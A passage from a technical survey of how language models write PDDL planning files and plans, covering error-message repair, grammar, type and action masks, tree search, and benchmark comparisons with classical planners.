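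Revision has a similar limit. VAL's messages can only improve a file if VAL checks the plan against the trusted files, because a sound solver's plan always passes against the files it came from. The solver's own messages don't require trusted files. In Logistics, using the solver's messages alone worked at least as well as combining them with VAL's, which suggests that many domain files were correct apart from their syntax. In Blocksworld, adding VAL's messages helped. The best pipeline there cut Qwen3-32B's syntax errors by 97% and its semantic errors by 47%.

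The 2026 paper also tested whether revision helps only because the model gets a second try. It compared one revision with two independent outputs, again counting the pair as correct if either output was. Revision did better in three of the four combinations of model and domain, but it no longer had an advantage when the model revised its file without the solver's messages.

Across four newer open models, writing PDDL in a single call beat writing the plan in a single call in five of eight cases. With one more call for a draft or a revision, the best PDDL-writing method beat direct planning in all eight. Direct planning's accuracy halved when the number of blocks rose from 10 to 20 and reached zero near 50 blocks, while writing PDDL in one call lost no more than 20% over the whole range. The two-call PDDL methods were more accurate than the one-call method on small problems, but their accuracy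 fell faster as problems grew.

### What error messages repair

*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2026) looks more closely at which errors a model can correct. Nine models wrote domain files for about 100 domains in three ways: the whole file at once, one action at a time, or the parameters, preconditions and effects of each action in turn. When a checker reported an error, the model had up to three attempts to correct the file. The error counts are totals for all nine models.

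| | Files that load | Syntax errors | Undeclared or clashing names | Wrong types or number of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once | 32.4% → 87.0% | 531 → 88 | 35 → 17 | 40 → 58 |
| One action at a time | 64.9% → 93.3% | 175 → 43 | 105 → 10 | 35 → 40 |
| One part of an action at a time | 61.1% → 92.7% | 203 → 42 | 113 → 9 | 33 → 31 |

The models fixed most syntax and naming errors, but hardly reduced the last group. The checker reports only one error at a time, so some type errors probably appeared only after the model had fixed a bracket. Many of the syntax errors in files written in one pass were trivial, because the model had not listed the PDDL features it was using, and ordinary code can work these out from the rest of the file.

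More detailed error messages helped models correct their files. One checker reported only that an element had the wrong type, while another named the action, the predicate and the position of the argument. Tantakoun and colleagues also numbered the lines of the file. With the more detailed messages, 91.0% of o3-mini's files loaded after correction, compared with 84.2% in an earlier study that used the first checker.

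Correcting a file so that it loads may change its meaning. Tantakoun and colleagues scored each action's preconditions and effects against a reference file. The score is 100 if the two sets are the same and falls with every missing or extra fact, and files that don't load score zero. Dividing the average precondition score by the share of files that load gives the average among those files, which was 71 to 76 before correction, depending on the pipeline, and 66 to 69 afterwards. The average may have fallen only because the files that needed correcting were for harder domains.

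A second experiment suggests that the corrections caused some of the damage. When GPT-4.1 had to fix the syntax after every action as well as at the end, its final score for effects fell from 70.7 to 62.9 in one pipeline and from 67.3 to 61.1 in another. The model often got an action to pass the syntax check by leaving things out. During correction, it saw only the faulty file and the error message, not a description of what the action was supposed to do. Sending the original description with each error message is a simple remedy that Tantakoun and colleagues recommend testing.

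Advice from another model was less useful than a checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested changes to 81% of the actions that a smaller Gemini model had written, and the precondition score fell from 65.9 to 55.2. It often advised removing a precondition that the description implied but didn't state, such as the hand being empty.

### Enforcing names and types during generation

A grammar for one problem can exclude undeclared predicates, wrong numbers of arguments and wrong types, but only if the names are known in advance. When the model also writes the domain file, the permitted names depend on what it has already written.

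ChopChop, the system by Nagy and colleagues, handles such rules by working with syntax trees, which show how the parts of a text fit together. The user supplies a grammar and one or more "pruners", functions that remove trees that break a rule. For each token the model proposes, ChopChop does the following:

1. It works out the set of all complete trees that could begin with the text so far. The set is usually infinite, so it stores it as a finite structure with loops.
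2. It applies the pruners to the whole set.
3. It checks whether any tree is left. If not, it rejects the token, and the model picks another.

In the dishwasher task, suppose the model has written `(:goal (inside dishwasher` and the candidate for the next token is a space. The PDDL grammar allows this. A type pruner would look up the declaration of "inside", which requires an item as its first argument, and remove every tree with a machine in that position. No tree would be left, so ChopChop would reject the space. It would have allowed the word "dishwasher" only if some item had a longer name starting with that word, such as "dishwasher-tablet".

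Nagy and colleagues tried this on TypeScript and a small functional language, not on PDDL. Three models each wrote programs for 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is). The table shows how many of the 360 programs from each model compiled:

| | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
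| Grammar | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| Grammar and types | 274 | 339 | 319 |

The grammar alone worsened results because it covered only part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. Adding the type rules improved results by more than the grammar had worsened them. The test doesn't show whether the programs performed the task correctly. The checks added 64 to 204 milliseconds per token, while CodeLlama 13B took about 81 milliseconds to produce a token without them.

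One model, writing in the functional language under a grammar mask, produced an English sentence that the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. The same can happen in PDDL, where the general grammar parses `(:goal (put the plate in the dishwasher))` as a fact with the predicate "put" and five arguments. A check on declared names rejects it at the first word, unless the domain file declares a predicate called "put".

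PDDL's types are much simpler than TypeScript's, so a pruner for them should be easier to write. It would still enforce the model's declarations, even mistaken ones. If the model declares "inside" with one argument, the pruner will block the correct `(inside plate dishwasher)` from then on. Nagy and colleagues saw a similar problem when a model declared a variable as constant and later needed to change it. The model usually couldn't recover, and at best it filled the space with harmless text such as comments. Loula and colleagues took a gentler approach for PDDL goals, using sequential Monte Carlo to lower the weight of doubtful partial outputs instead of forbidding them.

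The same checks can run on whole facts instead of tokens. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, 2026), the model builds the problem through JSON tool calls, such as one that declares an object and another that adds a goal, and never writes PDDL itself. A planning library stores the problem and rejects any call with an undeclared object, an unknown type or the wrong number of arguments. The model then receives the error or the updated problem and continues. This method doesn't need access to token probabilities, so it would also work with commercial interfaces.

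Qwen 3.5 122B exactly matched the reference problem in 2,544 of 2,550 cases from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in 2,535. Some problems had more than 350 objects and facts. The step-by-step checks may not fully explain this accuracy, since each model also had to review the finished problem before the solver ran. The models received the domain file too, and the descriptions followed templates that stated each fact in turn, so the task required more transcription than interpretation.

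### Having the model write the grammar

In *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) let the model choose a grammar for each task. Each worked example in the prompt contains a request, the few grammar rules needed for its answer, and the answer. For a new request, the model first writes the rules it expects to need and then writes the answer, optionally with a mask that enforces those rules.

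Having Codex, an early OpenAI code model, write down the grammar rules it needed before answering raised its share of correct answers to questions about US geography from 81.5% to 87.5% without any mask. Masks on both the rules and the answer brought it to 88.9%. With ordinary prompting, a mask for the full grammar added only 0.3 points, so most of the benefit came from writing down the rules first. When given the correct rules, the model reached 96.8%, which shows how much accuracy it lost by choosing the wrong ones. If the model leaves out a rule that the right answer needs, a mask makes the mistake worse by blocking that answer.

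In the same paper's PDDL experiment, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 finished PDDL problems instead of asking it to write them. The model wrote a grammar that listed only the actions it predicted the plan would need, such as picking up one particular block. It then wrote a plan from those actions, and a search program started its search from that plan. In Blocksworld, the program examined 124 states on average, compared with 180 when it started from a plan the model had written without a grammar. In Depot, a domain with trucks and hoists, the success rate rose from 40% to 80% when the grammar could also contain combined actions such as "pick up and stack". Each domain had only ten test problems. The search program guaranteed that any plan it returned was valid, so the grammar affected only the speed and the chance of finding one.

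### A goal that passes every check

Suppose there are two plates in the kitchen and the user says, "Put the dirty plate in the dishwasher." With the domain file from the earlier example, the model writes this problem file:

```
(:objects dirty-plate clean-plate - item
          dishwasher - machine)
(:init (hand-empty) (closed dishwasher))
(:goal (inside clean-plate dishwasher))
```

| Check | Result |
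|---|---|
| PDDL grammar | Passes |
| Declared names, number and types of arguments | Passes |
| Solver | Finds a plan: open the dishwasher, grab the clean plate, put it in |
| VAL with the same files | Accepts the plan |

The robot will wash the clean plate. None of these checks uses the user's request, so none can find the mistake. Neither a grammar mask nor a type pruner would have prevented it. The initial state can be wrong in the same way. If the file listed the door as open, the solver would leave out the first action, and the robot would end up holding a plate in front of a closed door.

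Researchers with a trusted problem file can compare it with the model's file, but a word-for-word comparison would reject many correct answers. Facts can come in any order, objects can have other names, and a goal can leave out facts that follow from the rest. *Planetarium* therefore defines when two problem files for the same domain are equivalent. Let I₁ and I₂ be their initial states, and G₁ and G₂ the sets of reachable states that satisfy their goals. The files are equivalent if there is a one-to-one renaming f of the objects such that

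f(I₁) = I₂ and f(G₁) = G₂

To test this, the benchmark's software turns each initial state and goal into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. It adds to each goal all the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then looks for a way to match the objects that makes the graphs identical.

In the dishwasher task, the goals `(inside plate dishwasher)` and `(and (inside plate dishwasher) (opened dishwasher))` are equivalent because the plate can only get in through an open door and the robot has no action for closing it. If the domain file included such an action, the two goals would no longer be equivalent. The step that completes the goals therefore depends on the domain, and Planetarium implements it for only three: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carrying balls between rooms) and a simplified version of Floor Tile (robots painting a floor).

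This test would not catch the wrong plate. Only their names distinguish the two plates in the file, so swapping them turns the wrong goal into the right one, and the files count as equivalent. Running VAL with the trusted file does catch the mistake, because the dirty plate isn't inside at the end. The equivalence test would catch it too if the domain had a "dirty" predicate and the initial state specified which plate was dirty.

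VAL with trusted files has the opposite weakness, since it tests one plan and not the model's files. If the model's domain file omits the fact that grabbing a plate fills the hand, the solver may still return "open, grab, put-in". VAL accepts that plan, so the faulty file counts as correct. The accuracy figures from Kagitha and colleagues may therefore be slightly too high.

Planetarium contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files. The descriptions range from explicit ones, which list every fact, to abstract ones, such as a request for a tower of a certain height. If a description doesn't specify which blocks to use, the test accepts any choice. The models of 2024 did especially poorly on abstract descriptions and large problems. *Planetarium* reports that 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed, so syntax errors explain little of the large gap between valid and correct files.

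### Judging a file without a reference

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) combined five checks to decide whether to accept a problem file without a trusted reference: a parser, a program that compares names and types with the domain file, a solver, VAL, and a language model that compares the problem file with the description. If a check fails, the generating model gets the reasons and can revise its file twice. The researchers compared the result with the reference only after the run.

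These are the results for up to 60 Planetarium problems per run, without worked examples in the prompt:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matches the domain's names and types | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Solver finds a plan | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| VAL accepts the plan | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Passes all five checks | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
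| Equivalent to the reference | 26.7% | 93.2% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 mini no longer made any errors that a grammar or type check could have prevented, but at least 14 of its 30 accepted files weren't equivalent to the reference. One worked example from the same domain raised the share of equivalent files to 41.7%. The model's typical mistakes in Gripper were in the initial state, such as leaving out where a ball was or whether a gripper was free.

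VAL added no information here because, in every run, it accepted plans for exactly as many files as the solver had solved. This is expected when both use the same files.

The critic is the only one of the five checks that uses the description, and it wasn't reliable. Rosa and colleagues read 24 files themselves and agreed with the critic on 13. They found 9 of the 12 files it accepted faithful, but also 8 of the 12 it rejected. Its objections can also make a good file worse. In three domains without an equivalence test, 66.7% of GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts matched the reference apart from object names, but only 56.7% did after the revisions.

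For the stronger models, almost all the accepted files on these problems were also equivalent to the reference. Their performance on problems with numbers and time is less clear. On problems in PDDL 2.1, GPT-5.5 passed all the checks in 98.3% of cases but matched the reference in only 6.7%. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, because the matching was strict and also covered numeric values and the quantity to minimise. Rosa and colleagues suggest running the plans for one file against the other, which would show how many of the differences matter.

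High scores on standard domains may also overstate how well a model would formalize a new one, because the model may have seen the standard domains during training. *ALPSBench*, a 2026 set of planning domains, was a response to this concern. Most of these tests also describe tasks much more explicitly than ordinary requests do, and Huang and Zhang found that accuracy falls as the wording becomes more natural.

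## Allowing only actions whose preconditions hold

Software can use an existing, correct domain file to constrain a plan while the model writes it, as well as to check the plan afterwards. With an action mask, the software computes which actions are applicable in the current state and blocks every token that doesn't belong to one of them.

### A mask that follows the state

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, build such a mask from a PDDL domain file. The software starts in the initial state and repeats four steps:

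1. It compares the preconditions of every action with the current state and lists the applicable actions.
2. It lets the model choose only tokens that begin or continue the spelling of an action on the list.
3. When the model has finished writing an action, it applies the action's effects to the state.
4. It makes a new list for the new state.

Let s be the current state, u the part of the current action that the model has already written, and V the vocabulary. Writing uv for u followed by the token v, the two sets are:

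A(s) = {a : Pre(a) ⊆ s}

allowed(s, u) = {v ∈ V : the spelling of some a in A(s) begins with uv}

The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest, as a grammar mask does. For the first action in the dishwasher task, with the same invented probabilities as before, this gives:

| Next token | Model | Grammar mask | Action mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| grab | 0.60 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
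| open | 0.30 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| pick | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| put | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0 |
| close | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The grammar mask allows "put", but the action mask blocks it because the robot isn't holding anything yet. Two actions later, the action mask will allow it too.

A single fixed grammar could do this only with separate rules for every state the robot can reach. That would be possible in this kitchen, but each additional fact can double the number of states. The action mask needs only the current state and computes the next one when the plan reaches it.

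### Why every finished plan is applicable

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. An empty plan leaves the world in the initial state s₀ and contains no action that could fail. If the first i actions are all applicable and lead to the state sᵢ, the next action is applicable too, because the mask lets the model complete only an action from A(sᵢ). The transition rule then gives the state sᵢ₊₁, from which the mask makes its next list. Every finished plan is therefore applicable from beginning to end.

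The proof covers only finished outputs, because a length limit can still cut the output off, as it can with a grammar mask. It also covers only what the domain file describes. With the faulty file from the first section, in which "grab" leaves the hand empty, the mask would allow "grab, open, put-in".

### Applicable plans that miss the goal

These are the states that the mask can lead to in the dishwasher task, up to the point where the goal holds:

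| Actions so far | Facts that are true | Applicable actions |
|---|---|---|
| none | hand-empty, closed | open, grab |
| open | hand-empty, opened | grab |
| open, grab | holding plate, opened | put-in |
| open, grab, put-in | hand-empty, opened, plate inside | grab |
| grab | holding plate, closed | none |

The model has a choice only at the first step. If it picks "open", the mask leaves one action at each of the next two steps, and these happen to lead to the goal. If it picks "grab", no action applies afterwards. With the probabilities above, the model picks "grab" two times out of three, or every time if the software always takes the most probable token.

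The result depends on when the mask allows a plan to end. If a plan can end after any action, the output is the single action "grab", which is applicable but doesn't reach the goal. If a plan can end only when the goal holds, the mask blocks every token after "grab" and the attempt fails. The second rule ensures that every finished plan reaches the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the model finishes one. Even without dead ends, the model could keep picking up a block and putting it down until it runs out of tokens.

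As ChopChop defines the terms, the action mask is complete but not sound for plans that reach the goal. It never blocks such a plan, but it also accepts partial plans that can't be extended into one.

The mask also distorts the model's probabilities, as a grammar mask does. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which adapts the CARS sampling method to agents that use tools, notes that masking actions and rescaling is exact only if all the surviving actions are equally likely to lead to a valid result. That condition fails badly here, because the chance of reaching the goal is zero after "grab" and one after "open". *Stateful CARS* corrects the distortion by reusing information from failed attempts, but the computation this takes can grow exponentially when the model's choices depend on everything it has written so far. Yidou-Weng and colleagues address the same problem by weighting each token by an estimate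 of its chance of leading to a valid plan. Another option is to try several continuations and see where they lead.

### Searching among applicable plans

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible outputs and spends most of its effort on the branches that have done well so far. In the version that Albinhassan and colleagues use for plans, each branch is a token, and one round looks like this:

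1. Starting from the beginning of the plan, the software follows the most promising allowed token at each step until it reaches a point it hasn't explored.
2. It adds a branch for each token that the mask allows there.
3. The model completes the plan from that point, still under the mask.
4. The software scores the plan and updates the average score of every token on the path.

"Most promising" combines two quantities. Q(v) is the average score of the plans that went through the token v. The other quantity is larger for tokens that the model finds likely and for tokens that the search has rarely tried. The software picks the token with the highest value of

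Q(v) + c · q(v) · √N / (1 + N(v))

where q(v) is the model's probability after masking, N is the number of visits to this point, N(v) is the number of times the search has chosen v, and c sets how much to explore.

Plans that reach the goal get a fixed positive score. Any other plan π gets

−h(s, G) − λ · |π|

where h estimates how far the plan's final state s is from the goal G, |π| is the number of actions and λ sets the penalty for long plans.

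The estimate h comes from classical planning. A common version solves an easier problem in which actions add facts but never remove any, and counts the actions in the solution. At the start of the dishwasher task, h is 3, and after "open" it is 2. After "grab" it is infinite, because no action applies there even in the easier problem. The estimate can miss other dead ends. From the starting state, "grab, open, put-in" also solves the easier problem, because grabbing the plate doesn't fill the hand in that problem.

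Suppose the first round tries "grab" and reaches a dead end, which the software scores as −1. With c = 1, the value of "grab" is now −1 + 0.667 / 2 ≈ −0.67. "Open" has no score yet, so its value is 0 + 0.333 ≈ 0.33. The second round therefore tries "open", and the mask leaves only one choice for each of the other two actions, which complete the plan.

In a finite tree that contains a solution, the chance that this search finds it approaches one as the number of rounds grows. This result doesn't give the chance of success after any particular number of rounds. It also depends on the mask. Earlier methods that searched over tokens kept only a few likely tokens at each step to limit computation, so they could discard the only path to the goal.

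### SEM-CTRL

Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2025), in *SEM-CTRL*, combined a mask of this kind with tree search before the household agent existed. They wrote the rules as an answer set grammar, which is an ordinary grammar with logical conditions attached to its rules. A simplified version for the dishwasher task might look like this:

```
open   → "open" machine         { :- not hand-empty.   :- not closed. }
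grab   → "grab" item            { :- not hand-empty. }
put-in → "put-in" item machine  { :- not holding.      :- not opened. }
end    → "end"                  { :- not goal. }
```

The sign ":-" introduces a condition that must not hold, so the first line rejects "open" if the hand isn't empty or the machine isn't closed. Another part of the grammar contains the background knowledge, including the initial state.

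The same notation gives three levels of control:

| Level | What the rules contain | Output that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | No conditions | "put-in plate", with no machine |
| Context | Conditions on how parts of the text fit together | "grab dishwasher", with the wrong type |
| World semantics | Conditions that also use background knowledge | "grab plate, open dishwasher" |

An ordinary grammar can enforce types for a fixed list of objects, as an earlier section showed. The context level can also express constraints that no context-free grammar can. For example, one of the test tasks is to write some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's.

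To build the mask, SEM-CTRL keeps every partial parse tree that fits the text so far. For each possible next token, a logic solver checks whether at least one of these trees can be extended with it without breaking a condition. This takes exponential time in the worst case, so the software stores and reuses partial trees. In the experiments, between 1 and 15 tokens were allowed at each step, few enough for the search to keep them all.

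Albinhassan and colleagues tested the parts separately on 50 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. "Best of several" means that the model wrote many complete plans and the software kept the one with the highest score. The figures are the share of problems with a plan that reached the goal:

| | No constraint | Grammar | World semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, one plan | 0% | 0% | 6% |
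| Llama 1B, best of several | 6% | 6% | 56% |
| Llama 1B, tree search | 12% | 38% | 76% |
| Llama 70B, one plan | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Llama 70B, best of several | 66% | 66% | 90% |
| Llama 70B, tree search | 46% | 62% | 98% |

For a single plan, the grammar changed nothing because every plan already parsed without it.

The semantic constraints raised the share of the 70B model's plans that were applicable from 40% to 100%, but accuracy rose by only ten percentage points, from 15 of the 50 problems to 20. The software always chose the most probable token here, so the constraints should have left the 15 correct plans unchanged. Of the 30 plans that had contained an inapplicable action, the constraints turned about five into correct plans and the rest into applicable plans that missed the goal.

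The published Blocksworld grammar allows the word "end" only when the goal holds, as does the last line of the example above. It also lets a plan stop without that word, which would explain how applicable plans could miss the goal. In their main argument, Albinhassan and colleagues prefer to keep the goal out of the rules and leave it to the search, so that one set of rules serves every problem in a domain.

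Much of the remaining gain comes from trying more plans. Picking the best of 50 plans written under the semantic constraints brought the 70B model to 90%. Tree search reached 98% with about 19 plans on average, so its benefit here was mainly that it needed fewer attempts. The gap is wider for the 1B model, which reached 56% with best-of-50 and 76% with tree search. There were only 50 problems, so each one changes the score by two percentage points.

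On all 600 Blocksworld problems the results were similar:

| | One plan, no constraint | Best of several, no constraint | SEM-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.0% | 4.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 8B | 2.0% | 27.3% | 90.3% |
| Llama 70B | 23.2% | 48.8% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model used without constraints or outside search, solved 98.5% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.5% and the older o1-preview 94.5%. The difference between o4-mini and the 70B model with SEM-CTRL was not statistically significant. All of SEM-CTRL's plans were applicable, so the 26% of problems that the 1B model failed were those where it used up its limit of 200 plans without finding one that reached the goal.

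SEM-CTRL with the 70B model generated an average of 589 tokens per Blocksworld problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini, 2,346 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2,458 for o1-preview. It also spent about 36 seconds per problem checking the constraints, which the token count doesn't include. The size of o4-mini is not public, so the comparison doesn't show which system needs less computing power.

### A household agent

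The agent in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* does chores in two simulated homes. A model that can read images first explores the rooms and lists where the relevant objects are. The agent then plans from this list without looking at further images. It takes its rules from a PDDL domain file, so nobody has to write a separate grammar. Its search uses a mix of distance estimates from the Fast Downward planner and can run for at most 250 seconds per task.

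Albinhassan and colleagues tested it on 200 tasks in VirtualHome, such as putting a wineglass in the dishwasher, and on 134 in ALFWorld, where the agent may also have to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in the simulator. For each model, the agent starts from the same list of objects in every row, so the rows differ only in how it plans.

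| | VirtualHome 4B | VirtualHome 9B | VirtualHome 27B | ALFWorld 4B | ALFWorld 9B | ALFWorld 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, no mask | 66.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| Free reasoning, no mask | 47.0% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| Action mask only | 84.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 78.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 29.2% |
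| Mask and search | 94.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, the mask alone was nearly enough for the two larger models. Successful plans from the 27B model averaged 6.4 actions and never exceeded eight. The model could evidently choose suitable actions as long as something stopped it from skipping a precondition. For this model, neither the mask alone nor search alone was significantly worse than the two combined.

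ALFWorld plans were a little longer on average, at 8.0 actions, but some had up to 30. With the 27B model, the mask alone solved 32.3% of tasks, search alone solved 29.2%, and the two together solved 95.5%. Search alone spends its time on plans that can't be carried out, while a model with only the mask follows the first plausible applicable action and can't go back when it leads nowhere. The combination also used up to 1.5 times fewer tokens than search alone and up to four times fewer than free reasoning.

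Free reasoning was a surprisingly weak alternative, and in VirtualHome it did worse than writing the plan directly. Repeating it with the sampling settings that the model's developers recommend hardly improved the results. Most of the agent's remaining failures came from objects it had overlooked or misplaced while exploring, not from planning.

### Model or search?

Both systems give the software a full description of the actions, the initial state and the goal, which is everything a planner needs. Neither study reports how a planner performs when given the same information. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). In that paper's tests, the planner LAMA solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld problems that ranged up to 477 blocks, so it should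 solve PlanBench's almost instantly. The household tasks also look easy for a planner.

The success rates therefore show that a language model does much better with a mask and a search than without them, but not that the combination is better than leaving the model out.

The mask-only result in VirtualHome is the clearest sign that the model contributes something. That test used no search or distance estimate, so only the model was steering towards the goal, and the 27B model reached it 98.5% of the time. In Blocksworld, the same kind of test gave 40% for the 70B model and 6% for the 1B model, so how much the model contributes depends heavily on the domain and on which model is used.

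A better model also makes the search shorter. On the 50 Blocksworld problems, SEM-CTRL had to try 71 plans on average before finding a correct one with the 1B model, and 19 with the 70B model. Albinhassan and colleagues then trained the 1B model on PlanBench examples:

| Share of the training data | One plan, no constraint | SEM-CTRL | Plans tried by SEM-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 76% | 71 |
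| 5% | 12% | 58% | 54 |
| 20% | 16% | 90% | 30 |
| 100% | 14% | 88% | 13 |

Even with all the training data, the small model solved only 14% of the problems on its own, but the training cut the search by more than 80%. Most of the accuracy comes from the rules and the search, while the model mainly affects how long the search takes. Neither study includes a more direct test, which would remove the model's influence by giving every allowed token the same probability and then count how many more plans the search needs.

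The model might also account for preferences that nobody wrote into the goal. A solver accepts any plan that puts the wineglass in the dishwasher, even one that first stacks three pans on top of it. A language model has been trained on enough text about kitchens to assign that plan a low probability. The household study suggests that its model supplies such preferences, but the study measured only whether the goal held at the end, so there is no evidence on this yet.

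### The cost of writing the rules

How well an action mask works depends on its rules, which someone has to write. For SEM-CTRL, this requires knowledge of the domain and of answer set programming, the logic language the rules are written in. Albinhassan and colleagues acknowledge that this may deter people. They suggest that language models could write the rules, which several studies have tried with some success. The mask would then enforce the model's mistakes as strictly as its correct rules. For instance, a precondition that is too strict could block every working plan.

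An agent that starts from a PDDL file, as the household agent does, can use the same description for masking, searching and checking. The description also has to be written only once per domain, rather than for each problem. But a solver can also use a complete and correct PDDL file, which weakens the case for having a language model write the plan.

The case for an action mask is stronger when only some of the rules are known, as with software agents that call tools. A company may know that its agent must not issue a refund before checking the customer's identity, but have no full model of what the tools do. A mask can enforce that one rule, though a solver couldn't plan with it alone. *Stateful CARS* describes two systems that work roughly this way. Agent-C blocks actions that break rules about the order of events, and ToolGate tracks a symbolic state and checks each tool's preconditions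 and effects.

An action mask also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial interfaces don't offer in the necessary form. A developer can approximate the mask by requesting one action at a time, with a JSON schema that lists only the actions applicable in the current state. This takes a separate call, and usually a new schema, for every action in the plan.

### Models that plan without a mask

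The Llama models in the SEM-CTRL tests are weak planners by current standards. Corrêa and colleagues tested stronger models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The models received the PDDL files and had one attempt per problem, without tools. VAL checked the plans. For comparison, classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. Like Huang and Zhang, Corrêa and colleagues also tested the models on problems with meaningless names, which make no difference to a classical planner.

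| | Problems solved | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu or DecStar, each of which had won a track of that competition. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions. These models can therefore write long applicable plans without a mask.

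Gemini's lead varied by domain. It did best where the plan repeats a pattern, such as making and serving sandwiches, where it solved 44 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, where several vehicles have to coordinate, it solved 16 problems and LAMA solved 34. Even with random names, its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the domain, for instance identifying Sokoban from the pushing of boxes around a grid. This happened in four of the eight domains, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total after the renaming. The models also used far more computing power than the planners, which often need only seconds.

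Newer models have gone further on smaller problems. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), every plan from OpenAI's Astra and from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 was legal and reached the goal, although the plans were about 8 to 13 moves longer than necessary. The study also covers weaker models:

| | All moves legal | Legal and reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
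| Astra, Fable 5, Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 84% |
| Sol 5.6 | 98.3% | 84% |
| Luna 5.6 | 95.2% | 60% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 56% |

An action mask would do little for any of these models. Haiku 4.5 failed on 44% of the puzzles, but only 3.4% of its plans contained an illegal move, and a mask can't help with the other failures. Sol 5.6's legal plans also reached the goal less often on longer puzzles, with the share falling from 94.2% when the shortest solution was 10 moves to 76.6% when it was 40. Searching over complete plans could help, since a program can easily check whether a plan solves the puzzle.

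Preconditions remain a problem when a model acts step by step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks described in ordinary language and checked every action against a PDDL model the agents couldn't see. When the models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted one step at a time, with a single inapplicable action ending the attempt, no combination solved more than 40%.

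Most failed step-by-step attempts ended with a violated precondition. The agents could query the current state before each action at no risk, but they mostly acted without doing so. They could also have completed the whole plan before acting, so the step-by-step version was no harder in principle. An action mask would have prevented these violations because it tracks the state whether or not the model queries it.

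These results may not hold for the strongest models. Success varied more between models than between prompting methods, and one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and already old when the study appeared. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the agents detected this in fewer than 10% of attempts. A mask wouldn't have helped them detect it unless they happened to reach a state with no applicable actions, like the one after "grab". An unsolvable task usually has plenty of applicable actions, and the mask would continue to allow them.

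## Steering towards plans that can still reach the goal

An action mask removes actions that don't apply in the current state, but it keeps applicable actions like "grab" that make the goal impossible to reach. A better rule would also account for how likely each token is to lead to a plan that reaches the goal.

Let α stand for everything the finished output has to satisfy. For a plan, that means correct JSON, applicable actions and a goal that holds at the end. After the text x, the next token w should then have a probability proportional to

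p(w | x) · P(α | xw)

The first factor is the model's own probability for the token. The second is the lookahead, the probability that the model, writing freely after that token, would produce an output that satisfies α. Park and colleagues' rule for grammars has the same form, with α limited to the format. If the lookahead were exact, the model would produce plans in the same proportions as if it wrote freely and VAL discarded every plan that failed, but without the failed attempts.

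As with grammars, the exact sum over all continuations is impractical to compute. One alternative is to generate several drafts in parallel and drop those that go wrong. Another is to compute the sum with a much simpler model that approximates the language model.

### Several drafts at once

Loula and colleagues generate several drafts with sequential Monte Carlo, the method described earlier as a correction for masking. They divide the checks into fast and slow ones. A grammar check is fast enough to run on every token in the vocabulary before the model chooses one. A simulator is too slow for that, so they run it only on text already in a draft.

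The method starts with N empty drafts, each with a weight of 1, and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** The model adds a token to each draft under the grammar mask.
2. **Reweight.** The software multiplies each draft's weight by Z · Φ(new text) / Φ(old text). Z is the total probability of the tokens that the grammar allowed, and Φ is the score from the expensive check, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
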